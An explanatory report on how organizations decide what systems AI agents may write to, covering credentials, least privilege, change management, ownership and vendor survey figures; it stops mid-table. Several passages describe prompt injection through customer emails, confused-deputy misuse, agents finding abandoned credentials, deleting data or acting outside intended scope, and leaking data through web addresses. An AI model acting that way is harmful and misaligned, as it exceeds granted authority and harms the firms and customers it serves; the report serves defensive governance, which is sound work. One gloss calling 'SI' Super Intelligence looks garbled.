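# How organizations decide what systems an AI agent may write to

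## What is write access for an AI agent, and which controls were there before agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. For example, an agent can issue a refund, while a chatbot can only answer a question about it and a person decides what to do with the answer. Companies now let agents change program code, databases, cloud infrastructure, payments, support tickets and staff records. These uses require write access, which is the ability to create, change or delete data, code, settings or money balances in a system.

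Organizations had rules about write access long before AI agents. They gave staff limited accounts, required a second signature on large payments and tested changes on a copy of the system first. Much of what they do about agents extends those rules to a new kind of user.

### From a request to a changed record

Suppose a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to change the delivery address on an order to the one in the customer's last email. The request goes first to the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The harness adds the shop's instructions and a list of separate tools for searching email, looking up orders and updating orders, then sends everything to the model.

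The model first returns text that names the email tool and some search terms, so the harness runs the search and sends the model the email it found. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows this exchange as a loop that can run several times before the agent does anything. On a later round, the model returns the name of the update tool, an order number and an address. The shop's records have not changed yet, because the model has only produced a request, which the harness may or may not carry out.

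To carry it out, the harness (or a connector behind it) contacts the order system and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The order system checks the credential, looks up what its holder may do, and accepts or rejects the request. If it accepts, it overwrites the old address and, in a well-run organization, adds a line to a log. The result goes back to the model, which may end the task or choose another step, such as emailing the customer.

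The shop can refuse the write at any point on this path, though some refusals hold better than others.

| Point on the path | How the organization can refuse | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Limit which staff may start the agent, and for what | Instructions hidden in text the agent reads later, such as the email |
| The model's choice of tool | Write a rule into its instructions: never alter an order that has shipped | A model that misreads or ignores the rule |
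| The harness | Leave the update tool off the list, block certain calls, or pause for a person's approval | Another tool with the same effect, such as a general command line |
| The credential | Issue none, or one that only reads, or one that expires in minutes | Anything the credential covers, whether or not the task needs it |
| The target system's permission check | Reject callers, actions or amounts outside its rules | A wrong write that satisfies the rules, such as a real address that belongs to somebody else |
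| The changed record | Hold the change as a draft, or restore the old value | Effects outside the system, such as a parcel already on the road |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, calls instructions alone a weak defense and recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. OpenAI sells agents, but the reasoning is sound because a check inside the order system works the same way whether the bad request came from a model's mistake, a stolen key or a malicious email.

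Such a check can be quite specific. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the standard US catalogue of security controls, describes attribute-based access control, in which a system can check the caller's job, the action (read, write or delete), the time and place of the request, and the sensitivity of the record. The order system could therefore let an agent update addresses but not delete orders. It usually has no way to check the purpose of a request. As OpenAI describes the problem, a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't establish which actions the organization has authorized there. For example, an agent that pays invoices might renew a lapsing subscription for an amount within its payment limit, and so commit the firm to a contract.

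*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against checking permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker who later takes over part of the agent can keep using permission granted at the start, even if it no longer fits what the agent is doing.

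### Whose authority the agent uses

The credential in the example can belong to the support worker. Under this arrangement, known as inherited permissions, the agent has all the access of the person who runs it. This happens when a worker gives the agent a password or runs it on their laptop under their own account. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call handing over personal and company credentials a common pattern, but they base this on public comments and conversations with the industry, not on a count.

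An agent that acts with a worker's permissions needs no new account and can reach nothing the worker couldn't. But those permissions cover the worker's whole job, which is more than the agent needs for a single task. If the worker may refund any order and edit any customer's record, so may an agent that only has to change one address. The log also shows the agent's changes as the worker's, so if the worker denies making a change, the log cannot settle whether the person or the program made it. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning proof of who acted that the actor cannot later deny. Fisher and Galluzzo single out financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it.

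Alternatively, the organization can give the agent its own identity, with separate keys and permissions. The log then records the agent's actions under that identity, and an administrator can suspend the agent without locking out the worker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, along with keeping a registry of agents and rejecting any agent that isn't in it.

A separate identity brings a different weakness, because the agent may hold permissions that the person giving it instructions lacks. In an example invented by the agencies, a company gives a patching agent broad write access to the files on its machines. An insider with no administrator rights asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when an untrusted caller uses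 its permissions in this way. The log is not much help either, because it shows an approved agent taking permitted actions. In a similar scenario about a procurement agent, the agencies warn that such entries look legitimate and delay detection.

The record doesn't show the agent when it inherits a worker's permissions, and may not show the worker when the agent has a separate identity. The usual proposal is to identify both. The worker delegates a task, and the agent acts "on behalf of" the worker with a token that names them both. OpenAI describes a version in which the token also reflects the task's permitted purpose and scope, and the agent's software exchanges it for a narrower, short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The order system can then refuse a request that the worker could not have made directly.

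It is less clear how far this has got in practice. Standards exist for parts of it, including OAuth, a widely used protocol for issuing limited access tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that firms could use these standards today. But in February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to handle delegation and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and still invites more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's term for AI).

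Organizations also choose how long an agent's authority lasts. They can grant standing access, which stays in force between tasks, or issue access for one task and then withdraw it. A support agent with standing write access can alter orders even when nobody has asked it to do anything. A permanent key is often the fastest way to get a trial agent running, according to the NIST post, but it does not prove who is using it. Anyone who obtains the key can call the service, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

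Under all of these arrangements, responsibility for the outcome stays with the person or organization that deployed the agent, not with the agent. This is true both in OpenAI's account and in ordinary business practice. But the six agencies expect that when one agent plans, another retrieves data and a third makes the change, fragmented logs will make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

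### The controls that firms already had

Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the access its task requires. Most firms apply it through roles, so a payroll clerk can open payroll records but not the source code. This limits the damage from both mistakes and stolen accounts, because anyone using an account can do only what that account permits.

Segregation of duties means that whoever prepares a change or payment may not also approve it. NIST's version, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is meant to prevent people from abusing access they legitimately hold, because a dishonest person who shares a task with someone else needs an accomplice. It also bars staff who administer access from administering audits. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a stricter control from the same catalogue, requires two qualified people to approve and carry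 out changes to selected systems. Both must have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved, and both are accountable for it. The organization may rotate the pairs to make collusion harder.

Firms also keep separate copies of their systems. Production is the live system that customers or staff depend on, and staging is a copy, as close to production as the firm can afford, where engineers try changes first. A mistake in staging might take an afternoon to fix, but it doesn't affect production as long as the staging credentials don't work there. For mistakes that reach production anyway, firms keep backups of their data and restore one when something goes wrong. Restoring a backup loses any data written since it was made, and it doesn't reverse payments or recall emails that have already been sent.

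Change management ties these together. It is the procedure by which an organization proposes, reviews, approves, schedules and records changes to live systems. Many firms take their version from ITIL, a widely used body of practice for running IT services, which sorts changes into three classes. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a commercial product that runs the procedure, sets out what each class requires:

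- A standard change is low in risk, common and repeatable, with a record of success. The organization approves the procedure once, and staff then follow it without asking again.
- A normal change needs two levels of approval, which can include colleagues or technical staff and a change advisory board, a committee that authorizes changes. Staff usually schedule it for a maintenance window, or at least outside periods when the firm allows no changes.
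- An emergency change repairs a major incident or installs an urgent security patch. It skips review by colleagues and goes straight to the board's approval group, in some cases after the damage has begun.

Organizations handle normal changes, the middle class, very differently. Metro State University's policy, *Change Enablement*, leaves them to a designated "change authority" and uses the board mainly to advise on high-impact changes. It also notes that ITIL 4 encourages authorization through peer review or automated tests. So a normal change may wait for a committee in one organization and for an automated test in another, and only the test has much chance of keeping up with an agent.

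### Why agents fit these controls badly

Each of these controls is designed for either a person in a fairly stable role or a program that follows a fixed path, and an agent is neither. The comparison below follows OpenAI's guide, except for the last row, which draws on a point about agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

| | Employee | Conventional software | AI agent |
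|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The employee, within a role | Its developers, in advance | The model, during the task |
| Speed | Human | Software | Software |
| A case outside the rules | Can stop and ask | Stops | May find a way to continue |
| The same request twice | Much the same work | The same steps | Possibly different actions |

The agencies recommend that an agent stop and ask in uncertain cases. An organization has to build this behavior in, because it cannot count on an agent to do this as it would a sensible colleague.

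Least privilege is the first control to run into trouble, because it requires a list of what the task needs. For conventional software, developers can get that list from the code. For an agent, nobody has it in advance, and Booth and colleagues ask the public how to set least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent with too little access gets stuck halfway through useful work, but widening its access permits actions that nobody intended. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents with broad access to try several routes to a goal and sometimes to delete whole datasets on the way. They add that even an agent with narrow access may find an abandoned credential and use it. A production key forgotten in a staging folder would let an agent confined to staging reach production.

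Guidance on segregation of duties is inconsistent. The six agencies suggest giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". They would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human for high-stakes ones. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue against relying on agents to review agents. Two agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and may be misled by the same malicious text, whereas two people make fairly independent mistakes. The paper supports this point more with argument than with measurement, and some of its authors work for firms that sell security testing or agent oversight, which they disclose. Their position is still more persuasive, because a second reviewer helps only by not repeating the first one's mistakes.

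Giving the agent its own identity creates another gap in the rule. If an engineer tells an agent to prepare a change and then approves it, the log shows two parties even though only one person was involved.

Agents make change management harder for both standard and normal changes. A standard change is approved in advance because its steps are repeatable, so work in which an agent composes its own steps doesn't qualify, even if the goal is the same every time. A fixed script that the agent merely starts could still qualify. Normal changes are reviewed individually, and Gekker and colleagues expect this review to become a bottleneck as agents produce more software and configuration, with tired reviewers approving requests with little scrutiny. They also see pressure to enforce security through the structure of the system instead. Backups offer less protection too, because an agent can make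 thousands of wrong writes before anyone looks, and if its credential also gives it access to the backups, there may be nothing left to restore.

When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security, respondents widely agreed that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting, according to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026). The respondents were self-selected, so this is the view of people with a stake in the subject. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists some of the most common requests in the filings, most of which a security team would have recognized twenty years ago: identities for agents, narrow credentials, least privilege, monitoring with a way to reverse changes, and human oversight that increases with risk.

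For now, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCCoE page's example of what enterprises are moving toward is an agent that deploys code to production.

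## Who decides what an agent may write to?

Before a shop's agent can change a delivery address, somebody has to give it write access to the order system. In a firm with a formal process, a manager requests the agent and explains its purpose, security and data specialists review the request, and an administrator grants access. The firm names an owner for the agent and repeats the review periodically. In other firms, the decision is less deliberate. An administrator switches on a connector, a developer supplies an existing access key, or the agent runs under the account of whoever starts it.

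A few companies have publicly described their formal process for deciding what an agent may write to. Evidence about the other ways this gets decided comes mostly from surveys, and security vendors sponsored most of those.

### The formal route

OpenAI recommends an inventory that lists, for each agent, an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Before expanding an agent's access, the firm should write down how the agent could fail or be abused and which of its actions need approval. New tools, data or autonomy call for another review, and a software update can too. A connector that was read-only when the firm approved it may gain a write action in its next version, giving the agent write access that nobody granted. OpenAI advises firms to block such new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them.

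Microsoft (2026) described its IT department's review process at a conference in April. Staff submit custom apps and agents through an intake form, and reviewers check them for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible use of AI, reading the code when necessary. The risk assessment covers which data the agent accesses, how broad its permissions are, and whether it runs under the identity of its user or its maker. It also covers whether the agent can write or only read, whether it acts outside the company's own cloud environment, and how autonomous it is.

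Each assessment has one of four outcomes. Microsoft approves the lowest-risk agents automatically and publishes the next group while the review is still running. Riskier agents wait for review and approval, and the riskiest need a special exception. The company had more than 500,000 apps and agents enabled at the time, so some automatic approval is hard to avoid. The presentation does not specify whether the second group can include agents with write access, which staff could then use before the review was finished. Microsoft says in a separate article that complex or far-reaching agents go through approval steps similar to those for professionally developed apps.

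Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee. It deletes agents that lose their owners or break the rules, but does not enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files and take no actions. When an employee leaves, Microsoft removes their personal agents. It keeps a team's agents as long as the team keeps confirming that it is accountable for them.

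Microsoft also limits who can build agents that take action, though its account is inconsistent. Its guide for other companies, *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, describes a rule that gives less technical employees only tools for building agents that look things up. Software engineers can also build agents that take action. Yet the same guide lists the full version of Copilot Studio, which is used to build agents that complete tasks, as available to all roles.

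All of this comes from Microsoft, which sells much of the software involved. The company is fairly frank in the April slides, however. It lists "partial blind spots" in monitoring and shows that some rules for managing ownerless agents were still undecided. The slides don't include the number of agents that reviewers rejected, which would help show whether the review changes anything.

GitLab, which makes software for developers, publishes an *Access Management Policy* that covers access in general. Somebody must approve a request before any access changes, and the company documents requests, reviews existing access and tracks exceptions. It withdraws access when employees leave and adjusts it when they change roles. Agents don't leave a company the way employees do, so a firm applying such a policy to them needs some other event to prompt the withdrawal.

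### Access that nobody formally granted

A connector links an agent to an outside tool or data source, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft controls these links by leaving new third-party apps off by default and not letting employees give apps access to company data on their own. Enterprise Management Associates, an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, and published the results in August 2026. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), written by Cequence's marketing chief, reports that 56% of organizations limit MCP connections to an approved list. According to Cequence's press release, 14% allow these connections without restriction, and only 49% of the firms with a list have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. Firms with such a team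 make up a little over a quarter of all those surveyed.

Some AI agents are connected to systems without the approval of security staff. Illumio, a security vendor, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, and 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected without security approval in the past year (Lagonsin, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 2026). In a survey that Zenity, another vendor, commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, 54% of organizations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents (*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, 2026). In another Alliance survey, reported by the payments news site The Paypers, organizations most often discovered previously unknown agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom tools and plugins (47%).

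The best evidence on keys and inherited permissions comes from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a report on 228 IT and security professionals whom the Alliance surveyed online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Baron asked how an organization typically determines an agent's access:

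| How the organization determines an agent's access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Predefined rules or automation logic | 25% |
| Permissions of the person making the request | 23% |
| The agent's own permissions | 18% |
| A shared or generic account | 11% |
| No explicit limits | 4% |
| Unsure | 16% |

About a third of respondents said their agents use the access of a person or a shared account, while 18% said their agents have their own permissions. The most common answer, "predefined rules", is hard to interpret because it could mean a careful policy or an old script.

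The work involved may be part of the reason. In the same survey, 27% of respondents said authentication and credentials for a typical agent take four or more days of engineering time. Baron suggests that this workload makes shared accounts and long-lived credentials practical shortcuts, though this is an interpretation that respondents did not report themselves.

An organization can also deliberately let an agent inherit a person's permissions within a limit. GitLab's agent platform uses a token that combines the identities of the person who made the request and the service account that carries it out. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent's access should not exceed that of either one. If a developer can change every project but the service account covers only three, the agent can change at most those three. Only the service account's permissions limit scheduled jobs, because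 no person starts them.

Agents tend to keep the access they are given. In the EMA survey, 38% of respondents said their firm gives new agents broad standing access and reviews it periodically, according to the news site TechInformed. Only 21% of organizations have formal processes for decommissioning agents, according to The Paypers. In another Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Oasis Security, 78% of organizations had no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*.

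Abandoned trials add to the problem. Cequence writes that many paused or dropped agent pilots left live credentials behind. In an EMA survey, 31% of respondents said that most of their pilots that didn't reach production had been paused or dropped, according to TechInformed. Cequence reports this as 31% of agent pilots, but the survey result can't show how many pilots ended this way.

### How much the survey figures can bear

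*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents to an Illumio survey now let AI decide and act in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve first. Illumio, which published the survey (Lagonsin), concludes that firms should restrict what agents can reach. The company's own software restricts which systems on a network can connect to each other.

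The 70% doesn't distinguish between kinds of decision, so a firm that lets AI close duplicate support tickets counts the same as one that lets it alter a live database. Fewer respondents agreed when the questions named an action, with 29% comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions. These figures measure comfort, not what firms actually permit. Among the 56% of respondents who accept more cyber risk than they did a year ago, 47% permit autonomous AI actions in production, so at least about a quarter of the whole sample does.

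*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) supports this more cautious picture, reporting that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. That is compatible with the 70%, because a firm can let AI make small decisions and still hesitate over large ones. In a November survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI can act on its own, but 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

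Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, at 25%, even though 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Respondents could name only two controls, so many of the other 75% may well define permitted actions too, without considering this a main control. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that a new agent's permissions are hard to define and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. He said firms therefore plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but seldom do so. Although Illumio sells products that restrict access, his explanation agrees with what EMA found about standing access.

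Of EMA's 202 respondents, 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, while 33% gave new agents only the access their task required. These answers conflict for at least 61% of respondents, who were confident without applying least privilege. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the share who were "very confident" as 48.5%, so at least 16% of respondents were very confident without applying least privilege.

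The same survey is the source of the claim that agents have acted outside their intended scope at 65% of firms, with measurable business impact at 29%. The 29% is a share of all firms surveyed, although IT Brew and TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* treat it as a share of the affected firms, which would be about 19% of the sample. TechInformed lists the full set of answers: 29% reported an impact, 36% a near miss, just over a third no known case, and 1% were unsure. These add up to 100%, and the first two make up the 65%. The unrounded figures also support counting the 29% against all firms, since 59 of 202 is 29.2%, the figure IT Brew prints.

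"Impact" is broad here. The answer option listed data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples, and EMA did not break the cases down by type or severity, so an agent that caused an hour's confusion and one that lost customer data could both count.

Surveys can also produce very different answers to similar questions. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 3% of EMA's sample said agents share or inherit credentials from user or service accounts. In Baron's survey, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. The wording probably explains much of this difference. EMA's main answers concerned whether the firm *requires* unique identities, and 32% said they require them but don't consistently enforce the requirement. Baron asked how agents' identities appear in practice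 and accepted several answers, so her figures are the better guide to what agents actually use, though some of those firms may have only one agent on a shared account.

The effect of wording is even clearer for auditability. Besides the surveys above, the table includes one by Rubrik, another security vendor, of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes the Rubrik survey.

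| What respondents said they have or can do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | Illumio, via Zorz |
| Easily produce a complete record of one agent's last 30 days | 54% | EMA, via Mascellino |
| Fully see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio, via Lagonsin |
| Very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's | 32% | Cloud Security Alliance, via Baron |
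| Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% | Rubrik, via Security MEA |

The samples differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the first and third rows come from the same respondents, and the share falls by 35 points when the question changes from general visibility to every action. The 84% figure for general visibility is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm could investigate a bad write. Respondents are also less confident when asked about an outside check. In a survey for the vendor Strata Identity, 84% doubted that they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behavior or access controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

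Sponsors can shape survey results through the questions they choose and how they present the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release on the Aembit survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reaches the figure in its title by counting everyone who did not answer "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. The release also reports that 85% of organizations use agents in production, while 18% have none in Baron's report, so the two figures cannot both be true of the same respondents.

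Unclear definitions are another weakness. Illumio's question about delegation refers to "AI", which could include a fixed program that uses a model in one step. In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently, so respondents in different companies have probably been counting different things. No one checked the answers against the firms' systems. The samples are also small. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

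A survey by the consulting firm Deloitte is less exposed to some of these problems. It covered 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs, and no security vendor appears as its sponsor. Only 21% reported a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear rules for which decisions an agent may make alone and which need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. However, respondents judged their own maturity, and Deloitte sells advice on improving it. The report dates from January 2026, so it may be out of date for firms that have expanded their use of agents since then.

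The surveys agree that many firms grant agents more access than the task needs, and that fewer firms can account for how that access is used than say they have visibility. They don't support a precise estimate of how many firms do so, and they provide little evidence of how firms typically make the decision. Experts don't regard the matter as settled either. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a ranking of security priorities that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Developing frameworks to manage and audit agents' permissions ranked third in importance.

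### Should the business leader or the security chief own the outcome?

Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use of an agent should own the outcome. He told Zorz that security ends up owning business decisions by default when a firm names nobody else, and that this is a mistake. He says the security chief should instead own the limits: what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly somebody can stop it. He adds that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable.

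Most firms don't assign responsibility this way. Baron asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, and separately who decides how agents log in and get access:

| | Responsible for an unintended action | Primary owner of agents' access |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% (with IT) | 28% |
| IT | Included above | 19% |
| Development or engineering | 25% | 21% |
| Business or product owners | 18% | No figure |
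| Identity and access team | No figure | 9% |
| The user who started the task | 6% | No figure |
| Shared between teams | 9% | No figure |
| No clear owner | No figure | 9% |
| Unsure | 15% | No figure |

Technical teams are therefore responsible in about half of these organizations, and business owners in fewer than a fifth. Some of the 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security vendor Trellix worried about their own liability for agents, as Pogorelec reported in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

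There are good reasons to make the business leader responsible. That person knows what the agent's work is worth and benefits when it goes well. A security chief who takes the blame for failures but gets no credit for successes has a strong incentive to refuse requests. Refusals can also weaken security, because staff may turn to tools that nobody supervises, a risk OpenAI points out too.

A business leader usually can't tell which systems a credential gives access to, and may play down a risk that would delay a launch. OpenAI's guide gives the security chief a larger role in the decision. It includes a checklist that security chiefs can use to decide which agents are ready for production, although it also calls for an accountable owner for each agent.

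Nandakumara's division is sensible, but it leaves a problem with write access. The security chief decides what the agent may change, and the business leader answers for the changes it makes. If the limits are too loose, each can blame the other. A firm could reduce this problem by having the business leader sign a specific list of systems and permitted actions, so that the leader knows what risk they are accepting. For the shop's agent, the list might permit only address changes on orders that have not shipped.

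Many agents have no identified owner who could decide what they may write to. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a survey for Zenity, only 15% of organizations could name an owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that between 26% and 50% of their agents had an owner.

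## How do organizations sort actions into allowed, approval required and forbidden?

The owner of an agent can sort its actions into three classes: those it may take alone, those that need approval first, and those it may not take at all. A single rule rarely suits every action. A shop's support agent might use the same credential to close a ticket and to refund an order, but a mistaken refund loses the shop money, while a mistaken closure usually requires only an apology.

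OpenAI's enterprise guide sorts actions in roughly this way for a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft of its change for others to review. It may not itself merge the fix into the shared code, bypass security controls or put code into production.

### What decides the class

OpenAI's guide lists questions to ask about each deployment, and these contain five criteria that also work for individual actions. The guide gives no weights or thresholds for the criteria, so each firm has to set its own.

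An action needs less protection if it is easy to reverse. A support worker can reopen a closed ticket in seconds, but a shop may never recover a refund from a customer who has since closed their account. Reading data changes nothing in the system, but it also needs some care because a firm can't always undo a disclosure.

The number of records and systems an action affects matters because errors multiply. Suppose an agent gets one record in 500 wrong. If it updates 50 records a day, it makes a mistake about every ten days, and a colleague can fix each one. If it updates all 40,000 customer records overnight, the company has about 80 mistakes to find in the morning. If the order system also feeds the warehouse and accounting systems, someone has to correct the errors there too.

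People notice some errors much sooner than others. A customer who gets too small a refund complains the next day, but one who gets too much may say nothing. A wrong tax code might go unnoticed until the end of the year. If the shop keeps its backups for only 30 days, an error that was easy to reverse at first may be permanent by then.

An action can also bind the firm legally or financially, as in OpenAI's example of an agent that renews a subscription. Even a message to a customer can make the firm liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares.

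The last criterion is whether untrusted text can influence the action. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents may shape an agent's behavior as directly as its user's instructions do. A support agent routinely reads untrusted text, since anyone can email the shop. The owner therefore has to consider the most harmful action an email could get the agent to take.

It makes sense to let the worst answer decide the class, because an average can hide a serious risk. Changing a supplier's bank details affects one record and takes a minute to reverse. But if a fraudster's email prompted the change, the next payment goes to the fraudster.

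### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's guide proposes three measures for comparing whole deployments and illustrates them with an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve before they go out. The last column applies each measure to such an agent.

| Measure | Definition | For an agent that drafts replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Which data and systems the agent can access, which actions it can take, and which destinations it can reach | Every case its credential opens, the drafts, and any outside service it can contact |
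| Effective blast radius | "the harm still possible after security controls are enforced" | A leak that the approver misses, or one that takes another route |
| Maximum completed effect | "the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required" | A bad draft, if approval really covers every way out |

The condition in the bottom row matters because approval controls only whether the agent sends the reply. The agent may already have read a sensitive record, and it could still disclose the contents by another permitted path. If it can also open web pages, for example, it could leak a customer's details by putting them in a web address that an attacker controls.

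Maximum completed effect is the most useful of the three for sorting actions, because it shows where an approval would reduce the harm. But it depends on what counts as an independent decision, which OpenAI doesn't define. OpenAI's examples include a person's approval and a fixed rule, such as a payment system that enforces a limit.

Suppose the shop's payment system checks that each refund the agent issues is no more than $50. If each refund is considered separately, the most the agent can pay out is $50. But an agent that issues 200 refunds of $50 an hour for ten hours overnight pays out $100,000, and every refund passes the check. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop it after 40 refunds. The shop should therefore work out how much the agent could pay out in total before a check on the total stops it.

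The guide's checklist for security chiefs, which includes an independent check before "sending funds, changing records or contacting customers", has the same ambiguity. These actions make up most of a support agent's work, so if only a person could make the check, the agent would need approval for nearly every step. Yet elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI wants routine invoices to go through without escalation. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if a fixed rule can also serve as the check. A second model's review is a weaker check, which OpenAI says can recommend escalation but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

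All of this is a vendor's recommendation, and OpenAI presents no data on whether firms that use these measures have fewer incidents.

### A support agent's five actions

The shop could sort its support agent's actions as follows, judging each one by the five criteria. Another firm could reasonably sort them differently.

| Action | Class | Reason | A stricter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Allowed | It changes nothing, and the agent can't work without it | Exporting every customer's cases needs approval |
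| Draft a reply | Allowed | The draft stays inside the shop | Sending the reply needs approval |
| Close a ticket | Allowed | Staff can reopen it, and the customer will probably object to a mistake | Closing thousands at once needs approval |
| Refund a customer | Approval required, except for small refunds under a daily cap | Money leaves the shop, and an overpaid customer may keep quiet | Refunding a card other than the one that paid is forbidden |
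| Delete a customer record | Forbidden | The loss may be permanent, and the shop may need the record for tax or a dispute | None |

Refunds are the hardest to place. Every criterion except the number of records counts against them, since an email from a stranger usually starts the process and the money may not come back. But small refunds are also routine work that a shop wants an agent to handle. A cap in the payment system lets the shop decide in advance how much it is willing to lose in a day. The rule about the card guards against the most likely fraud, in which somebody claims a refund for another person's order.

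The shop's staff can still delete data that the agent is forbidden to delete. Customers in the European Union, for example, can ask a firm to erase their data. The agent can find the records and prepare the request, and a member of staff can then check for legal reasons to keep anything and carry out the deletion. Firms normally have a month to respond, so the shop loses little by waiting for a person.

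An action can belong in a stricter class when an agent does it in bulk, even though each step is the same. If the agent wrongly closes one ticket, the customer writes again. But suppose a manager asks it to close all 5,000 tickets older than 90 days. Some of these customers are still waiting for a refund, and others have given up, so the shop can't rely on complaints to reveal mistakes. No one will read all the tickets before approving the job, but a supervisor could approve the rule for choosing them, check a sample of 50 and let the agent close the rest in batches.

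Bulk reading is even riskier, because a malicious email might expose every customer's data if the agent can export the whole customer list. The same email can expose little when the agent is limited to the sender's own cases.

An action's class also depends on what else the agent can do. OpenAI recommends reviewing capabilities in combination as well as individually, because an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the organization could disclose that data. If the shop later considers letting the agent send replies without approval, it has to account for the added danger of letting the agent read cases. It would need to either restrict which cases the agent can open or keep requiring approval for replies.

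### Whether firms do this

There is little public evidence of firms sorting actions into these three groups. Microsoft's review considers whether an agent can write or only read, but its four outcomes apply to whole agents rather than to individual actions. GitLab's access policy covers requests for access. A firm could copy either process and still have no list of what an agent may do without approval. Deloitte's definition of mature governance includes rules of this kind, and about a fifth of its respondents reported having mature governance.

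In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) examined selected large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. It described their weaknesses in a letter to the industry in April 2026. One concern was that staff used company AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, the firms relied mainly on written policy or checks after the event and lacked technical restrictions to prevent such use. APRA also found that the firms' management of identities and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents.

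Some large financial firms seem to have relied on written policy alone to forbid actions. APRA's letter contains no counts, and its finding about written policy concerns AI tools in general. It is still better evidence than most of the vendor surveys, because APRA supervises these firms and has no security product to sell them.

### Rules that settle some cases in advance

Laws and contracts limit how a firm may classify certain actions. The binding rules below apply to an AI agent because they already cover the work it does, although they don't list what AI agents may do.

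| Rule | Whom it concerns | Force |
|---|---|---|
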